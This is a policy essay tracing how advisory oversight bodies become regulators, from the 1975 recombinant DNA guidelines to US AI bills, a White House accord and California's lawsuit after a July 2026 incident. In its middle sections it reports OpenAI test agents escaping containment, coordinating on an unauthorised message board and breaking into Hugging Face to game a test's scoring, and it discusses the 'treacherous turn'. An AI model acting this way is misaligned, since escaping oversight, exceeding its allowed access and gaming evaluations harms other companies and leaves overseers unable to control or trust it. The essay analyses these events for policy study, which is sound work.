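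About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Nobody could measure how dangerous an experiment was, so they proposed matching precautions to the risk they could imagine. The NIH adopted this approach in guidelines issued in June 1976. The riskiest permitted work had to be done in the most secure laboratories, known as P4. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1977), researchers also had to use weakened strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that were less likely to survive outside the laboratory. An inspector could check both precautions without knowing whether the experiment was dangerous, so a workable standard was possible even though the risk was unknown.

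The guidelines were not law, and at first they bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies then adopted them for the work they funded. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that, under the current version, an institution that receives any federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including privately funded projects.

The NIH could also punish people. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and the NIH cut off some of his funding in response. A funding condition like this is stronger than advice but weaker than a licence, because a laboratory can escape it, but only by giving up the money. A company with no grants had no funding to lose, although most companies chose to comply. *Red Tape and DNA*,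 published in The Harvard Crimson in June 1978, reports the complaint that scientists could avoid the guidelines by taking private funding.

Congress seemed likely to close that gap. Early in 1977, Environmental Law Reporter described a near consensus that some federal law would follow. Four congressional committees held hearings that year on bills whose proposals ranged from halting the research completely to licensing it. A House subcommittee memo, Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, describes a milder measure that would have applied the guidelines to both public and private work for two years. One bill in each chamber cleared its committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A 1980 bill that would only have required private laboratories to notify the government also failed.

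The researchers whom a law would have restricted were well organised. In June 1977, 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress against Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. By then several scientists who had helped draft the guidelines thought they had greatly overstated the danger. The guidelines also weakened the case for a law, and *Innovation in biosafety oversight* lists their success as one reason the bills failed. Local controls also looked less threatening. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT but let them resume in February 1977 under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, as Time's *Doomsday* reports.

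Federal officials had also looked for an existing law they could use and concluded that they needed a new one. They considered the power to control communicable disease, but applying it to all recombinant DNA research would have meant arguing that such research could make people ill, which nobody had shown. Britain had no better proof of danger, but its Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already covered workplace risks in general, so ministers could use it to require laboratories, from August 1978, to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation. This suggests that in the United States the lack of a suitable general law mattered more than the lack of evidence.

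The American committee relaxed its rules as it gained experience. In 1981 the NIH exempted most experiments with the strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. Two scientists proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Congress would probably have taken longer to loosen a statute. Because the work proved generally safe, failing to pass the bills seems to have done little harm, though legislators could not have known that in 1977.

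With less laboratory work to supervise, the committee turned to gene therapy, which tries to treat disease by changing a patient's genes. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes how the committee reviewed its first proposed trial in 1989 and gradually lost this role as the field matured. After 2016, only about 1% of proposals needed its review, and in 2019 the NIH ended the reviews. A new committee replaced it, with a wider brief to discuss emerging biotechnologies. In May 2025, the new committee's members learned that the government was closing it, and they met for the last time that September.

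### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals and do not represent governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Their main task is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, which governments discuss at the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and excludes military uses from the panel's work.

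The panel cannot require developers to hand over records or allow testing of their models, so it relies on published research and whatever companies choose to share. It also reports once a year, though the leading models change every few months.

Giving the panel stronger powers would have required the agreement of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. The United States opposed even the advisory version, voting against the appointment of its members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, and arguing that the UN was exceeding its role.

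The closest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate research since 1988. It published its first report in 1990, governments signed a framework treaty in 1992, and in 1997 they agreed to binding limits on rich countries' emissions. The panel still has no power to issue orders. An advisory panel can therefore contribute to binding rules without gaining powers itself, but governments have to negotiate those rules separately and can refuse to ratify them, as the United States did in 2001.

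### From advice to authority

| Body | What it could do at first | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| US Bureau of Mines, 1910 | Research | Inspection from 1941, and mandatory fines under a 1969 law |
| Australian gene technology committees, from 1975 | Advice, backed by public funding | A licensing regulator replaced them in 2001 |
| British Voluntary Licensing Authority, 1985 | Voluntary licences | A licensing regulator replaced it in 1991 |
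| US recombinant DNA committee, 1974 | Advice, backed by federal grants | Its successor last met in 2025 |
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 | Studies for Congress | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 |
| US pandemic office, 2022 | Advice to the president | Empty for about a year from mid-2025 |

Neither expertise nor a workable set of rules explains why only some of these bodies led to binding powers. The Office of Technology Assessment employed respected specialists, and the recombinant DNA committee advised the NIH for 45 years, but neither did. The American DNA guidelines were at least as detailed as the British voluntary licences, yet only the British scheme led to binding powers.

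The cases differ most clearly in whether people with political influence came to want a law. British scientists wanted one because they feared a ban, and Australian companies because they wanted a clear route to market. In American mining, the owners had little wish for a stronger regulator, and the pressure came from repeated explosions. American biologists had also feared strict legislation, but the guidelines and falling estimates of risk removed that threat before they needed a statute to protect them. Six cases chosen for contrast cannot show how often each of these pressures leads to a law.

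An advisory stage helps when it produces something a legislature can adopt, as the British and Australian schemes did, but it is not always necessary. The United States licensed private reactors from the start because the government already had expertise from building its own.

The advisory stage also causes delay when legislators can treat advice as if it were control, as Congress did for decades with the Bureau of Mines. Delay did far less damage with recombinant DNA because the danger turned out to be small. The AI safety institutes are still advisory, and there is neither a likely ban nor a series of deaths to move them beyond that role. Grant conditions would not give them much leverage either, since the leading developers rely mostly on private investment.

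A statute alone does not protect an advisory body. The Office of Technology Assessment closed even though Congress never repealed the law that created it, and the law still required a pandemic office when that office had no staff. Few people outside government have to change their plans when such an office stops working. By contrast, if Britain's fertility regulator stopped issuing licences, clinics would eventually have to close, so they have a strong interest in keeping it open. Oversight of gene therapy continued after the American biotechnology committee ended, because a trial still cannot begin without FDA authorisation.

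## AI law before and after the OpenAI agents' break-in of July 2026

American law on advanced AI was already changing when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers in July 2026. Two states had passed laws on the most capable models, members of Congress had drafted several bills, and the White House wanted federal law to override state laws. Nobody died in the break-in, so the months since are an early test of how much a non-catastrophic shock can change.

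### What state law required before July

California's main AI safety law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model they release. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

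New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The bill legislators first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force during the July break-in.

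Both laws regulate through disclosure. Either state can punish a company for failing to report, but neither can refuse it permission to release a model or order it to withdraw one.

Even these laws faced opposition in Washington. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the California Attorney General opposed in several letters to congressional leaders. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the administration still needed Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state rules for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch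 Bill* (2026).

### The break-in

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The breach had already come to light, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

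METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face's own investigation had suggested it was to steal the answers. The difference matters little for regulation, because in both accounts the agents attacked a real company to do better on a test.

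OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The phrase fits, since the event did little lasting damage but made the danger of losing control of more capable agents easier to believe. In its first statement, which CFO Dive quotes, OpenAI said the main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities, and it promised better containment and monitoring. But someone who accepts that account may see a need only for a stronger test environment at the company, rather than for a national regulator.

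Outsiders could not easily check which reading was right, because OpenAI held most of the evidence about its own agents. After a mine explosion, by contrast, anyone can count the dead. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in as a critical safety incident, although the law is meant to make companies report such events. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The law does require large developers to plan for the risk that a model they use internally, including an unreleased one,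 will evade oversight.

### A shutdown bill within two days

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. They wrote in their press release that the danger of advanced models was "no longer theoretical".

The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the announcement. The sponsors already had a proposal and used the break-in to draw attention to it, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

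Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing, if the operator had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. The department could then order the company to slow, suspend or shut down the system, and could inspect it for compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

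These would be binding powers to require disclosure, carry out inspections and stop an activity. The bill includes no licensing, so a company could release a model without first getting permission.

The draft's definition of a covered incident is the best evidence that it was not written with the break-in in mind. The definition includes a system that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, which is what OpenAI's agents did. But it applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents began their attack during a structured test. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, while the test used a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors might answer that an attack on another company's computers is no longer a test, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The wording allows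 both readings, and the sponsors kept the exception when they introduced the bill ten days after the date on the draft.

Lawyers have similarly questioned whether the EU's AI Act covers research and testing. SB 53, the Kill Switch Act and the EU's Act all focus on models that the public can use, but the July break-in happened before the public could use the models involved.

### Competing bills in September

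Congress did little in August, when members are usually away. On 3 September Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would cover, for example, how to keep an inventory of agents and a record of their actions that nobody can secretly alter. They would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*).

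The bill deals with agents more directly than the Kill Switch Act does. But it mainly addresses companies that use agents, while the agents in the July break-in belonged to a developer testing its own models. Several security companies support the bill, and they could gain customers for the tools that the standards would require.

California acted faster than Congress. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028. The other sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the break-in did not prompt them, though it may have made them harder to veto. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through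 2026 midterms and beyond* that neither law requires a kill switch.

That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. One reason he gave was that AI developers sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity this decade. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that shares in AI companies fell. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the dangers of their companies' products.

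By 10 September the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would have placed a "duty of care" on developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block models.

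Those terms would have given the federal government more power over AI than any American law does, but taken power from the states. On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged senators not to make that trade, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups wanted mandatory audits and binding federal standards that states could exceed.

In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dates from 2025. One purpose of the bill, according to its text on Congress.wiki, is to base regulatory decisions on empirical testing. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme for models above the same 10²⁶ threshold that California uses, and companies that refused would pay at least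 $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in their letter that recent attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. Hawley also sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in for a planned subcommittee investigation.

None of this produced a vote before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would not act, while Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 29 September, negotiations between Cruz and Klobuchar were reported to be at a standstill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session between the election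 and the new Congress.

### The White House accord

Later that day the White House announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them.

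The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The federal task force that oversees it adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and agreed on dates with the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
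- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies choose their own auditors and write the standards, and no official can fine a company that misses a deadline. The accord is therefore weaker than the disclosure rung of the ladder, although a company that breaks a promise to the president takes a political risk.

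The controls do address the kind of failure that occurred in July. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says they are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this wording has no exception for testing. The accord therefore reflects the break-in more clearly than the best-known bill does, though only the bill would be binding.

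### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office had announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

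Xinhua identifies two legal grounds, neither specific to AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its nuisance law protects rights that the public shares. Britain similarly used a general law when it applied its workplace safety act to genetic experiments in 1978. An old, general statute can cover conduct that a newer, more specific one does not, but a court has to decide whether it applies.

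The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the case, the total would be $3.5 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The state's other requests matter more. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. Disobeying an order to change would be contempt of court.

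*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit may also give the White House accord more force than it was meant to have. If a state can sue a company for misleading the public about safety, it might be able to sue one that promised to hire an auditor and never did.

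### Plans for the next Congress

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest leadership post on 18 November. He still hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing and audits, and has proposed a select committee on AI.

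Obernolte and Trahan's June draft has become the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast found no revised bill text matching the outline. This is a large change for California and New York, because the earlier version could have kept their laws from going beyond disclosure.

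Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint congressional committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The 1946 committee was unusually powerful because it could send its own bills to both chambers. It also became a strong supporter of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Moran and two Democrats are setting up a House caucus on AI safety, an informal group that cannot write law on its own.

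| Measure | Text older than OpenAI's announcement? | Binding? | Who would enforce it | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, by eight days | If passed | Homeland Security Department | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly, from a June draft | If passed | Federal government | Sponsors revising it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Apparently not | Mostly not | Federal agencies, for their own systems and contractors | Not passed |
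| California's two audit laws | Yes, from 2025 | Yes | A state agency | Signed, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Apparently not | If passed | Commerce secretary | Not passed; talks stalled in September |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, from 2025 | If passed | Energy Department | Not passed |
| White House accord | Apparently not | No | Nobody; company boards review compliance | Signed, first deadline 31 December |
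| California's lawsuit | Uses older laws | If the state wins | A court | Pending |
| Joint committee on AI | Apparently not | No | Nobody | Proposed |

### How much the break-in caused

The lawsuit and Hawley's inquiry are the clearest effects of the break-in, because both are about it. The break-in probably also led to the Stop Rogue AI Act and the accord's wording on unexpected access. Most of the other bills with binding powers predated the break-in, and their sponsors used it as evidence for them.

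The cause of the Senate talks is less clear. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive. The talks became public within days of the resignation and seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, which supports this account, although Congress's August break explains part of the seven-week delay. The break-in may also have made the resignation more persuasive. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before 2026, but those warnings had not prompted Senate leaders to negotiate a bill. When senators heard this warning in September, they had a recent example of agents escaping control, and the coalition that wrote to them on 16 September cited both the incidents and the whistleblowers.

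Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the timing. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but large majorities had held similar views for years. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if development slowed. Neither poll can show that the break-in changed many minds. The break-in may have changed how much people cared about the issue, but questions about support don't measure that.

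The companies also changed the politics. On 9 September OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national safety requirements and asked congressional offices for a law. Wilson's theory would predict opposition from an industry that has to bear the costs, but a single federal law could spare OpenAI from following many state laws. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican critic, suspects a worse motive and argues that technology executives write the laws that regulate them.

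The election did more than anything else to change which bills could pass, and there is little reason to think the break-in caused the result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders said AI had become a major campaign issue across the country, but he is not a neutral observer, because he wants to pause advanced AI. Even with control of both chambers, Democrats will need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them.

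### Four and a half months by historical standards

By 6 December 2026, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement, Congress had passed none of the AI safety bills, which is normal for this stage. The new-drug clause was still only a proposal 138 days after the elixir poisonings of 1937, and it became law about four months after that. Congress took 13 months to pass a mine safety law after the Farmington explosion. Even the Chernobyl conventions, which required little, took five months.

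Responses that needed no new law came sooner. The European Union's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within five weeks of OpenAI's announcement, using powers that took effect on 2 August under a law passed in 2024. The White House signed its accord after ten weeks, and California sued after almost four months.

The usual pace of legislation is a bigger problem when the technology changes quickly, though. Farmington's mines changed little between the explosion and the passage of the law. The models that OpenAI tested in July are already no longer its most capable, and a law that took 13 months would pass in August 2027 and govern systems that nobody has yet built.

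Birkland usually allows two years for an event's effects to appear, which here means until July 2028, but several outcomes will be clear sooner. Any bill the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to start again with new committee chairs. By February it should be clear whether all six companies hired auditors and set standards, but not whether the auditors found anything or could make a company act on it.

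It is also too early to tell whether the accord will lead to a law or take the place of one. Britain's voluntary licensing of embryo research led to a statute, while the American guidelines on recombinant DNA helped persuade Congress that it need not act. British embryologists accepted licensing because they feared a ban, which the House of Commons had backed in an early vote on a bill that never became law. The six AI companies face no comparable vote, and a Senate draft that would have let the government block their models has stalled.

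## What to build if dangerous AI capabilities arrive without a warning shot

Nobody died in the July break-in, and the agents left enough traces for investigators to reconstruct what they did. A later failure could be far worse, and it may come without a milder one first. This possibility is one argument for giving regulators powers early.

1. Governments have mostly given safety regulators binding powers after people were harmed.
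2. AI systems may gain dangerous abilities before they cause any harm that the public notices, or the first serious harm may be too large to learn from.
3. A government that waits for harm may therefore act too late.

### Testing the argument

The history of well-known agencies supports the claim about timing, with exceptions such as Britain's fertility regulator and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. But the claim implies only that governments will wait unless somebody persuades them not to. Whether waiting is dangerous depends on how AI develops.

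AI models have already shown dangerous hacking abilities before public release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that models attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States while companies were still developing and testing them. But these incidents also suggest that there will be some warning. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of experiments that went wrong, and failures that are caught this often give plenty of notice. Other dangers may give less notice. For example, the first sign that a model had helped somebody design a pathogen could be an outbreak.

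A warning is also less useful if progress speeds up after it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. In the more cautious *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but doubts that progress would inevitably keep accelerating afterwards, because researchers might run short of computing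 power for experiments.

Wiener's point that societies cannot learn from the largest catastrophes matters here only if the first serious AI failure is also an enormous one. In most industries, small accidents far outnumber large ones. AI could be different if a system with goals of its own behaved well until nobody could stop it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". The agents in July attacked while people could still catch them, but a list of known failures would leave out any system that had successfully hidden its intentions.

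Waiting for a warning before regulating may fail, and some invented figures show how easily. Suppose a catastrophe is coming, with a 70% chance that a clear warning arrives first, a 60% chance that officials interpret it correctly, and a 50% chance that they then get a law into force in time. Waiting would work only 21% of the time, even though each step has at least an even chance of success. This calculation leaves out how likely a catastrophe is, the question people disagree about most.

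### How far AI could advance while a legislature acts

Whether a law takes effect in time depends partly on how quickly AI improves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

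Dividing a delay by the 3.6-month doubling time gives the number of doublings, and two raised to that number gives the growth factor. Roosevelt signed the 1938 drug law about 8.5 months after the elixir deaths, long enough for about 2.4 doublings, or fivefold growth.

| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the two conventions | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6-fold |
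| Elixir deaths to the 1938 Act | 8.5 | 2.4 | 5-fold |
| Farmington explosion to the 1969 Act | 13 | 3.6 | 12-fold |
| Grand Canyon collision to the Federal Aviation Act | 26 | 7.2 | 150-fold |

The table illustrates a ratio and does not forecast what AI will be able to do. Nobody knows whether the trend will last 26 months, and extrapolating it further gives absurd results. Over the nine years Britain took to set up its fertility regulator, the trend would produce 30 doublings, or roughly billionfold growth. Also, being able to manage tasks 150 times as long does not make a model 150 times as dangerous.

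The doubling time seems fairly solid as a summary of the test results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A 10% change in the doubling time, in either direction, would put growth over 26 months between about 95-fold and 260-fold.

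The tests are less certain to represent real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a computer, and come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80% success rate and found that extrapolations from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's.

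A constant gap of that kind would not change the table, because both measures would grow at the same rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If ability at real work doubled every seven months, for example, it would grow 13-fold during a 26-month delay instead of 150-fold.

However, the table measures delays only until governments adopt a text, and enforcement can take much longer. At METR's rate, the EU's two-year wait to enforce its rules on general-purpose models would allow another hundredfold increase. Such a delay would most weaken a rule that names a particular test or ability, while a general power to inspect advanced models would stay useful for longer.

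### The dispute over warning shots

People who expect a warning shot to help can point to the two treaties that governments agreed on within five months of Chernobyl. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible for now because the United States and China each want an advantage and international bodies lack expertise and power. A crisis could make inaction worse for governments than cooperation, but the paper calls preparing for one "explicitly second-best" because agreement without a crisis would be better.

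Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if nobody can deny the problem, it harms all the major powers equally, respected experts already work in the field and institutions for cooperation exist. Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matter. The paper counts Chernobyl as a success, though the disaster did not harm the major powers equally. Still, the list helps explain why the July break-in produced no treaty. The break-in struck one American company, and no international body had the authority to investigate.

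Sceptics fear that people would ignore a warning, because after a run of minor failures they can come to believe that failures are harmless. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. That record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Tens of thousands of AI incidents without a death could have the same effect.

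People could also misread the event. For example, an AI system controlling a railway could cause a collision that the operator first blames on a signal, the software supplier on a faulty update, and a union on staff cuts. By the time investigators identified the AI system as the cause a year later, Parliament might already have passed a law on signals.

Even when everyone knows that AI was involved in an incident, they may disagree about the lesson. Eight days after OpenAI announced the July break-in, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. MacCarthy and Beier drew almost the opposite conclusion, that the experiments were dangerously designed and that policymakers should oversee scientific protocols for AI research. Klonick's warning is a good reason to be careful with the companies'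 own accounts, but OpenAI's agents did enter another firm's computers.

A warning could also lead to bad policy. Legislators might restrict the release of new models but let companies keep training and using them internally. Such a rule would not have prevented the July attack, and it would give outsiders less chance to discover what the models can do. It might still slow development, since a company that cannot sell a model has less money to build the next one.

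It is unusual for so many developers to call their own products dangerous, and legislators can investigate the claim without taking it on trust. Some people think these warnings are already clear enough that governments need no warning shot. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) argues that industries do not usually ask to be regulated, so when they do, the debate about whether to act should be over. But such a request does not settle the debate, since a company may ask for a federal law to escape stricter state laws.

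The dispute affects when to use political effort more than whether to prepare. People who are confident that a warning shot will come can save demanding proposals until then, but those who doubt it should seek modest binding powers now, while there is still time to persuade people by ordinary means.

### Bills and treaties drafted in advance

The easiest preparation is to draft a text that a government can adopt quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties. Governments would settle the scope and main duties in advance, divide the rest into modules so that they can choose those that fit the crisis, and plan to enforce the treaty through existing bodies.

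The paper's example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials led the drafting of an amendment years before governments agreed on one in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The draft evidently saved time, but governments adopted it when their interests aligned, not after a disaster. The case is therefore better evidence for drafting early than for waiting for a crisis.

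Reducing a delay from 26 months to 8.5 would avoid almost five doublings at METR's rate, or 29-fold growth. But drafters have to guess what will go wrong, and the AI Kill Switch Act's exception for structured testing shows how easily they can be mistaken. Modules would help only if somebody had thought of the right one. Drafts also need regular revision, and few legislators will spend time maintaining a bill they do not expect to pass.

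### Wider duties for existing bodies

A government can also widen the duties of a body that already has staff. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest giving the AI safety and security institutes formal roles in a crisis, because they already test models and have agreements with the main developers. The institutes could form joint teams to respond to incidents abroad. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover market failures caused by AI. An organisation can often change its own procedures without waiting for a treaty.

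Expanding an institute would be faster than founding an agency, but it could weaken the voluntary cooperation that makes the institute useful. Developers might share less with an institute that could later shut down their models, so any new enforcement powers would need to come with a legal right of access. A wider mandate would also achieve little without more staff, and the EU's AI Office is already understaffed.

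### Early powers to inspect and demand information

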